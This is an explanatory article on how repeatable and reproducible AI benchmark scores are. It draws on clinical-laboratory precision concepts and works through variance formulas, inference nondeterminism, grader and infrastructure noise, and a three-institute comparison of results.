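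A fairer way to compare agents is by the share of the total variance, P(1 − P), that comes from repeated tries at the same task. That share is 100% for model A and zero for model B. Corrected for having only five tries, the leaderboard's figures imply a share of about 45% for the agent that scores 12.9% and 30% for the agent that scores 79.2%. Across all 15 agents on GAIA, the share ranges from about 25% to 60%. These agents have both stable weaknesses and a good deal of random error, so a vote would help them, but only to a limited extent.

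GAIA's three levels of difficulty also provide a rough test of the comparison with a laboratory cut-off. If medium tasks were nearest the cut-off, their results should vary most. Rabanser and colleagues considered this possibility but found that consistency usually rose or fell steadily with difficulty, depending on the model. This is compatible with the variance formula, which doesn't require medium tasks to vary most. If a model's chance of success falls from 0.9 on easy tasks to 0.6 on hard ones, its results become more variable as difficulty increases. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.1, they become less variable.

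Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton University's *Key Findings* suggests that larger models' results vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The squared measure may also explain the pattern, because it gives a small model credit for failing the same tasks every time. Both explanations could be true, and comparing models with similar scores would help to separate them.

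The agents also varied in how they worked, which the agreement between verdicts did not show. Rabanser and colleagues compared the actions each agent took on its five tries, first by how often it used each type of action and then by their order. The mix of types was much more consistent than the order. On GAIA, the amount of computing used for the same task also varied a lot. These differences may matter to a company that has to audit an agent's work or budget for it, even if the final result is always right.

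The five tries nearly met repeatability conditions. GAIA agents browse the live web, which can change between tries, and τ-bench agents talk to a simulated customer whose messages may vary. Some of the measured inconsistency may therefore come from the sample (the web or the customer) rather than the instrument (the agent).

### Rewording the question

Rabanser and colleagues tested rewording separately. They had GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of hurried users, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They divided the score on these versions by the score on the original wording, capped the ratio at 1, and called the result prompt robustness.

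Robustness in this sense differs from repeatability because the input changes. In the laboratory, the counterpart is a second blood sample with the same glucose concentration but more fat in the serum. If the analyser gives a different reading, it may still be precise, and the fat may be interfering with the measurement. The team's newsletter post, *New Paper*, blurs the distinction when it describes running each task "five times, with instructions paraphrased".

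The GAIA leaderboard shows why outcome consistency and robustness to rewording need separate figures. One agent has a rewording ratio of 1.00 but an outcome consistency of 0.58, so rewording did not lower its score even though its results on identical tasks varied widely. Another has a consistency of 0.84 but a rewording ratio of 0.77, a weakness that repeating the original tasks would not have revealed.

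The ratio compares average scores, so an agent could fail different tasks after the rewording and still get 1.00. The reworded tasks may also differ in difficulty from the originals. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. A reworded version asks for the population of Paris, so the model no longer has to identify the city.

### Humanity's First Exam

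*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines repetition and variation in a single measure. Its benchmark has 544 text and image questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*), each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout.

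Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently on repeated tries and across the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues call this stricter measure family pass^4. They also define an ordinary pass^4, which measures repeatability by repeating the identical question. The widely quoted 86% is the family figure, so it mixes repeatability with robustness. A variant with different objects may even have a different answer, which makes it a new question rather than a rewording of the same one.

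Much of the fall from about 97% to 86% would be expected from a model that is right 97% of the time. If a model has a 97% chance of success on each try, four independent tries will all succeed only 89% of the time, and the family measure requires at least four successes. The fall still matters to a company that relies on the model for a long series of simple tasks, because the chance that every task succeeds shrinks in the same way.

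The best five models also reached 100% on family pass@4, the lenient counterpart of the measure, so they could answer at least some questions in every family. They seem more like model A than model B, occasionally missing questions they can usually answer. But errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than on text.

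How Kelly and colleagues chose the questions also affects the figures. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. The 86% therefore describes easy questions that a model had already failed, and consistency on easy questions in general is probably higher. The filter also kept questions that a model failed by chance rather than because of a lasting weakness. If all five models had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one failure in their 20 tries, and the question would then pass this part of the selection.

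## How much the score moves when nothing is changed

Rabanser and colleagues had agents try each task five times, which showed how often an agent's results on the same task agree. A leaderboard usually gives one score for the whole benchmark, and that score varies less than the individual answers because bad luck on one question often cancels good luck on another. If we treat this score as the result, its repeatability is the standard deviation of the scores from repeated runs.

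### Why identical requests get different answers

Scores vary between runs partly because the software draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random. It uses a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a run is reproducible if the seed, the model, the prompt, the settings and the details of the arithmetic all stay the same.

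Rounding can change a model's answers even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token, so a different order shifts its probabilities slightly.

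The order in which the numbers are added can change because of other people's requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums partly according to the batch size. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* was published in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. It identifies varying server load, which changes the batch size, as the primary reason nearly all hosted models give varying answers (quoted in Willison, 2025).

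Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect on a small model by processing the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 changes occurred at near-ties, where the leading token was at most about 5% more probable than the runner-up. When they processed the texts one at a time again, nothing changed.

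A rate of 0.19% can affect many answers because each token depends on the ones before it. On school mathematics problems, 54% of the answers differed somewhere between the two conditions before Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty applied the remedy they were testing. The effect also depends on how many digits the computer keeps. In a comparison of three number formats, the coarsest produced 320 changes, a finer one produced 45, and the 32-bit format produced none but required roughly twice the memory and computing.

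A quick test can easily miss the problem. One model's results did not depend on the batch size with texts of 512 tokens, but with texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 disturbed more than half of the steps. The arithmetic is exactly repeatable for a given batch size, so the disturbance is technically a constant error for anyone who can hold the batch size fixed, though it looks random to a customer who can't see the server's load.

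Servers also store the computations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect of this reuse by sending requests one at a time, which ruled out batching as a cause. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token in all ten set-ups. With reuse, one model took a different course than it did when computing afresh in 37.4% of multi-step tasks with 16-bit weights, and in 82.5% with weights compressed to four bits. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The score did not detectably change, so reuse behaved like random error at that level and added no measurable bias.

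Engineers can force the computer to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode for SGLang, a program that runs language models on servers. In 50 trials, a single prompt in batches of varying size produced three or four different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. The deterministic mode slowed the server by 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' original version. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for deterministic output forced the whole batch onto the slower arithmetic and cut throughput by 56%. Slowdowns like these give commercial services a good reason to leave such modes off.

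Rounding also affects results at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding noticeably shifts token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly affects those near 0 or 1. Agents' scores can also vary for reasons outside the model that no seed can control, such as changes to the live web or a database that responds too late.

Making a run deterministic also doesn't make its score more accurate. If a model averages 70% over many runs with an SD of 1.6 points, a fixed seed might give 68% every time. The repeats agree because they are copies of one draw, as if a laboratory measured a sample once and recorded the same reading for a month. A slightly altered model would get a new draw even with the same seed, so chance variation still affects comparisons between two versions.

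### The variance of a score

How far a score might be from the figure it is meant to estimate depends on chance in each attempt and on the choice of questions. One can calculate both contributions from the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success on that question.

Suppose a benchmark has N questions and the evaluators run it R times. For one question, the average of R independent tries has a variance of p(1 − p)/R. Averaging p(1 − p) over all the questions gives the within-question variance. The score is the average of N such question averages, so if the questions stay the same, its variance is

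within-question variance / (N × R)

Now suppose that the questions are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. The value of p then also varies with the draw, and its variance across the pool is the between-question variance. A randomly drawn question's average over R tries has a variance equal to the between-question variance plus the within-question variance divided by R. Averaging N independently drawn questions divides this sum by N:

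Var(score) = (between-question variance + within-question variance / R) / N

R appears only under the within-question variance, so more runs reduce only that part. N divides everything, so more questions reduce both.

If a model is always right on 120 of a benchmark's 200 questions, always wrong on 40, and right half the time on the other 40, its expected score is (120 + 20)/200, or 70%. Only the last 40 questions contribute to the within-question variance, which is 40 × 0.25 / 200 = 0.05. The between-question variance is the average of p² minus the square of the average p, or (120 + 10)/200 − 0.49 = 0.16. The two add up to the total variance, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

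| Number of runs | SD of the average score on the same 200 questions | Standard error for new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 0.7 points | 2.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.8 points |

The run-to-run SD is √(0.05/200), or about 1.6 percentage points. Treating the 40 uncertain questions as coin tosses gives the same figure. The number of these answered correctly has an SD of √(40 × 0.25), or about 3.2 questions, which is 1.6% of 200. Most single runs will therefore score between 67% and 73%.

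Only this run-to-run SD is precision in the laboratory's sense, specifically repeatability. The 2.8 points that remain after unlimited runs are item-sampling error, which arises because the benchmark contains these 200 questions and not 200 others.

Item-sampling error has no exact counterpart in a clinical laboratory, which reports the glucose in one patient's blood and makes no claim about other patients. It is closer to the error a chemist makes when estimating the pesticide in a shipload of grain from a few scoops. But the chemist can take new scoops, whereas most benchmarks use the same questions for years. If the 200 questions happen to be a little easy for the model, they will be just as easy on every run. The error therefore acts as a bias of unknown size and direction across repeated runs, and would appear as scatter only if the questions were changed.

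A given number of answers therefore yields a smaller standard error for new questions when it covers more questions. With 400 answers, the standard error is 3.0 points if the 200 questions are each run twice, and 2.3 points if 400 questions are each run once.

### Which error bar belongs to the score

The correct error bar depends on what the score is supposed to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) formally defines two measurands, benchmark accuracy (on these questions) and generalized accuracy (on similar questions in general). In the example, the estimate is 70% for both, but the standard error for one run is 1.6 points for benchmark accuracy and 3.2 points for generalized accuracy.

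As a shortcut, many evaluators divide the SD of the individual results by √N. In the example this gives √(0.21/200), or 3.2 points, which is right for generalized accuracy but twice as large as it should be for benchmark accuracy. NIST found the same pattern with real models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The shortcut produced intervals that were valid for generalized accuracy, although repeated tries could narrow them, but much too wide for benchmark accuracy.

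Keller and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. This method estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question, and uses both to predict the chance of a right answer. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the simpler methods, but it requires more assumptions about how ability and difficulty combine. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

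NIST also used this method to compare between-question and within-question variance on two tasks where a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One task consists of word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table task varied less between tries at the same question but more from one question to another. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, because a score of 83% fixes the sum of the two variances at about 0.14.

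### Coding agents at temperature zero

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the run-to-run SD directly on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks. In each task, an agent must fix a reported problem in real software, and a test suite checks the repair. The researchers combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

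In each set-up, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. For example, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% with one scaffold, but a team that ran it once could have published a score anywhere from 28.8% to 32.4%.

Setting the temperature to zero did not make scores more repeatable. The SD stayed the same or rose in every comparison, in one case from 0.7 to 1.2 points. The increases may be due to chance, because an SD estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4%, so an evaluator who chose it for repeatability would have measured a much weaker agent.

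Bjarnason and colleagues traced the variation to very early differences. With the same scaffold, half of the diverging pairs of DeepSWE-preview runs had diverged by the fifth token at the normal temperature, and by the 56th at temperature zero. In one case at temperature zero, two runs of another model, Qwen3-32B, matched for 93 tokens before one continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code and the other with a plan to check the source code more generally. The narrower search led to a repair in the wrong place, which broke the program, while the broader one led to a correct repair.

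These results make small published improvements hard to interpret. If each score comes from one run with an SD of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has an SD of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, so two identical agents will quite often score 2 or 3 points apart. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point improvement requires about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement requires 36. The calculation covers only random error on the same 500 tasks, so even 36 runs would not show that the better agent would also score higher on other tasks.

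### How much repetition can buy

With a fixed set of questions, enough runs will reduce the error as far as anyone wants. For new questions, repeated runs can reduce it only to a limit, which Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, and submitted every program to the site's automatic judge. They used two versions of the prompt and ran each five times, which gave them 15,840 verdicts.

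With one run, the variance is (between + within)/N, and with unlimited runs it is between/N, so repetition can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1 + within/between. For the median model this factor was 1.34. Because an interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 14%. For the model with the most variable answers, the factor was 1.71 and the narrowing 23%. The reductions are small because, for about 80% of the problems, the models either passed all five runs or failed all five. In the 200-question example, the factor is 1.31 and the narrowing 13%.

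Zhou and colleagues also show that counting five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as they should have been for the same 99 problems. Pooling five runs in the 200-question example would cause errors by the same factors. It would give a standard error of √(0.21/1000), or 1.4 points, but the correct figures are 2.9 points for new questions and 0.7 for the same 200.

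With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate at the 95% level, including the top three.

Extra runs may still be worth paying for, because a good new problem costs much more than another answer to an old one. If a problem costs c times as much as an answer, the best number of runs per problem for a given budget is √(c × within/between). Using a within/between ratio of 0.28 for these models, Zhou and colleagues calculated that five runs would be best if a problem cost about 88 times as much as an answer. They see a stronger reason to repeat runs, which is that one run can't separate the two components, while two or three give a usable estimate.

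The 23% limit applies to this benchmark at a temperature of 0.3 for most of the models. Higher temperatures or more problems of medium difficulty would raise the within-question variance and make repeated runs more useful. Some of the variance that Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models may come from the judge, since 7.3% of the runs failed by exceeding a time limit, and identical code can take slightly longer on one submission than on another.

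### When the grader varies as well

Scores varied most on LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of 95 tasks for agents that use outside tools. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 runs of it with the same model and settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with an average of 69.4% and an SD of 5.4 points.

The grader is a language model that writes a list of criteria for the task and then judges the agent's work against it. It writes a new list on every run, so it may judge the same work against a lenient list on one run and a strict list on another. Because Vaghasiya and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, their 5.4 points combine the agent's variation with the grader's. As they point out, separating the two would require grading the same stored records of the agent's work many times. A laboratory similarly measures one prepared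 sample repeatedly to separate the instrument's noise from the noise of preparation.

The run-to-run SD of 5.4 points is large for a benchmark of 95 tasks. If the results on different tasks are independent, the SD is largest when every task has the same chance of success. At an average score of 69.4%, that maximum is √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points. The measured SD is higher, but chance could explain the difference, because the 95% interval for an SD from 23 runs is about 4.2 to 7.6 points. Either nearly all the variance came from inconsistent verdicts on the same task, or something such as a fault in a shared tool moved many tasks up or down together in some runs.

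Evaluators could test whether results on different questions move together from run to run if they kept the result for every question. Wang (2025) shows in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that adding up the variances of the individual questions estimates the run-to-run variance much more accurately than comparing total scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions. Wang's method assumes that the questions are independent, so if total scores vary clearly more than the individual questions imply, something is affecting whole runs.

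### Why the swings differ in size

| | SWE-bench Verified | LeetCode problems | LiveMCPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 99 | 95 |
| Runs per set-up | 10 | 5 | 23 |
| Grader | Test suite | The site's automatic judge | Language model that rewrites its criteria |
| SD of a single run's score | 0.7 to 1.8 points | At most about 2.5 points for the median model | 5.4 points |
| Within-question share of the variance | About half in a typical set-up | About a quarter for the median model | At least three-quarters, if tasks are independent |

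The published averages, SDs and variance estimates imply the shares in the last row and the limit of 2.5 points for LeetCode.

Much of the difference in run-to-run SD between SWE-bench Verified and LiveMCPBench comes from the number of tasks. The SD is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so if LiveMCPBench had 500 equally variable tasks, its SD would be about 2.4 points instead of 5.4. That is still above the highest SD for the coding agents, and the changing criteria probably account for some of the remaining gap.

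LeetCode and LiveMCPBench have almost the same number of questions, so size can't explain the difference between them. On LeetCode, a model writes one program at a low temperature and a test suite checks whether it works. On LiveMCPBench, an agent takes many steps, any of which can change what it does next, and then the grader adds more variation. Coding agents on SWE-bench Verified also take many steps, but a fixed test suite grades their work, and their within-question share is between those of the other two.

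The widely quoted ranges exaggerate the contrast, because a range tends to grow with the number of runs. If scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of ten runs are on average about 3.1 SDs apart, and the best and worst of 23 about 3.9. The SD doesn't tend to grow with the number of runs, so it is better for comparing studies.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Much of the item-sampling error disappears when two models answer the same questions and the evaluators compare them question by question. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard questions, both models lose points, and the difference between them changes much less. The general formula for a difference is

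Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Treating the two scores as independent sets the covariance to zero.

Suppose a second model takes the 200-question benchmark and behaves like the original model, except that it always answers 10 of the 40 impossible questions correctly. Its expected score is 75%, a lead of 5 points. The table shows how large a lead must be to be statistically significant at the 5% level, for this example and for Wang's figures on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions.

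| Method of comparison | 200-question example | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent scores, one run | 8.7 points | 11 points |
| Independent scores, averaged over many runs | 7.6 points | 8 points |
| Question by question, one run | 5.3 points | 8 points |
| Question by question, averaged over many runs | 3.0 points | 2 to 4 points |

The 5-point lead is significant only with the method in the last row. Pairing cancels the difficulty that the models share but leaves each model's random error, which averaging then removes. The remaining uncertainty comes from questions on which one model is consistently better than the other.

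Wang applied this analysis to more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. In the paired differences, within-question variance usually exceeded between-question variance, so averaging over runs could make comparisons much more sensitive. Zhou and colleagues' limit of 23% is consistent with this because it applies to the interval around one model's score, where most of the variance comes from differences in difficulty between questions. In the 200-question example, unlimited runs narrow the interval for a single score by 13% and the interval for the paired difference by 43%.

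Temperature also affects how much averaging repeated runs can help. On the CRUXEval benchmark, Wang found that the variance of paired differences was mostly between questions at a temperature of 0.2 and mostly within questions at 0.8, with a similar total. Zhou and colleagues, working mostly at 0.3, compared neighbouring models on the same 99 problems over five runs. They still could not separate most of them, because the gaps were too small to resolve with so few problems. More problems would help with comparisons inside one scaffold, but Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found that the choice of scaffold adds an error to model rankings that extra tasks cannot remove.

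Wang offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. With one run per model, the standard error of the paired difference between two models is usually close to the standard error of a single score, √(P(1 − P)/N), where P is the score and N is the number of tasks. For two models near 50% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a lead has to exceed about 4.4 points to be significant.

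## What changes with the day, the hardware or the evaluation team

A run-to-run SD describes repeatability, the variation when one team runs the same set-up again and again. Someone reading a published score may care more about how much it would have differed on another day, on another server or with another team. Laboratories call this variation intermediate precision if the team stays the same, and reproducibility if the team changes.

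### How the variances add up

A shorter form of ISO's model for a result is

y = m + B + e

Here m combines the true value with the bias of the method, B is the laboratory's own component of bias, and e is the random error. Since B differs from laboratory to laboratory, its variance adds to that of e:

reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

Repeating a measurement in one laboratory reduces only the repeatability variance. With a between-laboratory SD of 4 and a repeatability SD of 3, the average of nine repeats in one laboratory has an SD of √(16 + 9/9), or 4.1, compared with 5 for a single result. No number of repeats will bring it below 4. Similarly, rerunning the same benchmark questions does not reduce item-sampling error.

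In a benchmark, B includes everything a team keeps the same from run to run, often without thinking about it. Examples are the prompt's wording, the limit on answer length, the program that extracts the final answer, the server's memory and the company that hosts the model.

Intermediate precision is the precision of results when some of these conditions vary within one laboratory. *Evaluating Assay Precision* (Chesher, 2008) shows how to separate the effect of the day from random error, using an example in which a laboratory measured calcium in the same material three times a day for five days. Readings from the same day had an SD of 23.5 µmol/L. The five daily averages had an SD of 17.8, but random error alone would give averages of three readings an SD of about 13.5. Subtracting the variances leaves an SD of √(17.8² − 13.5²), or 11.6 µmol/L, for the effect of the day. A doctor should therefore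 expect an SD of √(23.5² + 11.6²), or 26.2 µmol/L, over the five days.

Measuring everything in one run would have missed the 11.6. The omission makes little difference in this example, but a laboratory can't know that until it has measured on several days. Chesher also warns that the conditions during a single run may be unusually good. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) therefore has manufacturers spread their measurements over 20 days. For longer-term estimates, another CLSI guideline recommends three to six months of routine control data, according to Westgard.

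### The same request on the next day

Companies can change the software around a hosted model without telling anyone, so AI evaluation results may also depend on the day. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested this with a language model used as a judge. Each of their 100 requests asked the model to rank ten solutions to an arithmetic problem. A day later they sent the same requests, byte for byte, to the same model name. They had decided in advance that at least 99% of the rankings should match exactly, but only 78% did.

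Zhu and Zhang at first called this overnight drift. But a next-day comparison also includes ordinary random error, as the daily calcium averages do, so it has to be checked against a same-day comparison. They therefore sent the batch of 100 requests five times a day, at least two hours apart, on two days, and later repeated this over five more days. They also tried models from four companies. The table gives the median share of rankings that matched exactly between two batches.

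| Model | Batches from the same day | Batches from different days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, two days | 80.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen, five further days | 81.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen, in the four-company comparison | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Mistral | 74.0% | 74.0% |

Same-day and different-day agreement were practically equal in every row, so the change of day did not cause the disagreement. The judge would have failed the 99% requirement just as clearly if both batches had been sent on the same day. In the laboratory's terms, the judge had poor repeatability, and its intermediate precision over these days was no worse.

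During the five-day round, same-day agreement fell to 78% on one day but was between 80% and 82.5% on the other four. Random error may therefore vary somewhat from day to day, and the records contained no advance sign of which day would be worst.

The finding means that combining repeated requests from one day can reduce the disagreement between rankings. Zhu and Zhang simulated combining several rankings into one, using the amount of disagreement they had measured. Exact agreement rose from 80% for single rankings to 98% for combinations of five. If the day had caused the disagreement, five requests on the same day would have shared its effect, and combining them would have helped much less.

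Requiring two rankings of ten to match exactly is also very strict. Of the 22 rankings that changed overnight in the original test, 11 differed only in the order of two neighbouring items. The judge picked the same winner in 95 of the 100 rankings and put 98.6% of all pairs in the same order. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks produced many near-ties, which a tiny disturbance can reverse. A judge that only has to mark answers right or wrong may well be more consistent.

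Repeatability requires constant conditions, and the table shows how little customers of a hosted service can do to check them. Some companies return a "fingerprint", a code meant to identify the software set-up behind an answer. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, although about 12% of the rankings did. OpenAI's took 19 different values in one day, and rankings with matching fingerprints agreed no better than the rest. The table doesn't show which company runs its servers best, because the models differ too.

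To control the conditions, the researchers also ran a judge on a private server, with software designed to give the same results whatever the batch size. When the server was otherwise idle, 98.7% of the rankings matched. With eight other streams of requests running, 89.3% matched, about as low as on the commercial services. Zhu and Zhang describe this as an 8.4-fold rise in disagreement, but that figure excludes malformed replies. If those count as disagreements, agreement fell from 92.8% to 83.0%, and disagreement rose 2.4-fold.

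This experiment covered one model on one server. It shows that load can cause as much disagreement as the commercial services produce, although it doesn't prove that load causes the disagreement on those services. Load would fit the rest of the evidence, because traffic on a busy service changes from minute to minute as well as from day to day.

### How much memory the agent gets

An agent needs a computer to work on as well as the server that runs the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) measured how much this computer affects results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark whose tasks an agent carries out by typing commands. Each task runs in a container, a closed-off part of a server with its own share of memory and processor time.

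Anthropic began to suspect a problem when its benchmark scores didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory for each task, and Anthropic's servers shut a container down the moment it used more. The company that hosted the leaderboard's runs let containers exceed that amount briefly. Repeated runs on Anthropic's own servers could not have revealed the difference, because every run had the same strict limit.

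Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks, with the same scaffold, under six settings ranging from the strict limit to no limit. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limit.

| Change in resources | Tasks lost to infrastructure failures | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| From the strict limit to three times the recommended amount | Fell from 5.8% to 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
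| From three times the amount to no limit | Fell from 2.1% to 0.5% | Rose by almost 4 points |

Raising memory to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented many crashes but hardly improved the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have reached a wrong solution anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose more than twice as much as the crash rate fell, so at least half of the gain came from something other than fewer crashes. With plenty of memory, the agent could use methods that were impossible before. In a task that involves fitting a statistical model, for example, some AI models start by installing a large collection of data science software, which exceeds a tight memory limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which works under a tight or a generous limit.

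A tight limit therefore favours models that work economically, while a generous one favours models that can make good use of a powerful computer. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

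Anthropic noticed that agents' scores seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured the effect. Such an effect would not contradict Zhu and Zhang's results, because a judge that answers slowly can still give the same ranking, whereas a slow agent with a time limit may not finish.

Benchmark tasks can also become outdated. Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks in version 2.1, and pass rates rose most on tasks that models had been failing because of drift, unsuitable resource limits or faulty specifications. Several tasks that no model had solved turned out to be solvable.

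For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method of setting limits. The maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose limits low enough to be practical but high enough not to affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. The exception was Anthropic's Sonnet 5, which sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, so limits that don't affect most models may still lower the score of one that uses unusually many tokens.

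### The same model at different companies

Anyone may host an open model, so evaluators can test the same model through different companies. The research group Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 through 15 providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model's scores ranged from about 80% to below 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. The causes included empty or cut-off answers, length limits lower than advertised, and settings that never reached the model.

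This gap is far too wide to be ordinary random variation, and some of the lowest scores come from what a laboratory would call a broken instrument. But a team that used only one of these providers would have had no reason to suspect a problem, because its runs might have agreed closely with one another at 40%.

Epoch AI also found differences between the standard programs that evaluators use to run GPQA-Diamond. One sets the temperature to 0, another to 0.5 and a third to 1, and their prompts are worded differently. The same model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

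Sometimes the teams don't even use the same questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* mentions that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for two of its models because of infrastructure problems. A model that scored 70% on those 477 tasks could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on the other 23.

### Three institutes test one model

In the autumn of 2024, government AI safety institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in a pilot that came close to being a laboratory comparison. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results for two benchmarks: GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test that includes some questions the text doesn't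 answer. The F1 score for SQuAD 2.0 gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the one in the key.

| | Singapore | UK | US | SD of the three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 0.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 4.7 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet their scores differed by 6.5 points. The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to the limit on answer length and to how their programs picked out the final number. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%.

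The correction reduced the SD of the three scores from 3.4 points to 0.9. Both figures estimate the reproducibility SD, which includes random error from each team's own run as well as differences between teams. If results on different questions are independent, the run-to-run SD on GSM8K's 1,319 questions can't exceed about 0.7 points at the first average score and 0.55 at the corrected one. Subtracting even these maximum variances leaves a between-team SD of 3.3 points before debugging and 0.7 after it.

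The ± figures don't explain the gap either. They match the usual formula for the standard error, √(P(1 − P)/N). For the UK's score, √(0.948 × 0.052 / 1319) is 0.6 points, and for the American score the formula gives 0.5. They therefore allow for item-sampling error, but all three teams used the same 1,319 questions, so that error can't explain why their scores differ.

The correction to Singapore's score amounts to about 83 questions. Singapore could have repeated its original test a hundred times and got roughly 89.9% each time, because the fault was part of its set-up. Comparing results with other teams, as clinical laboratories do through external quality assessment, revealed the fault. ISO notes that large differences between laboratories may mean that the written method is not detailed enough. That was the problem here, because the teams had agreed to use eight examples and step-by-step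 reasoning, but each team chose its own length limit and way of extracting answers.

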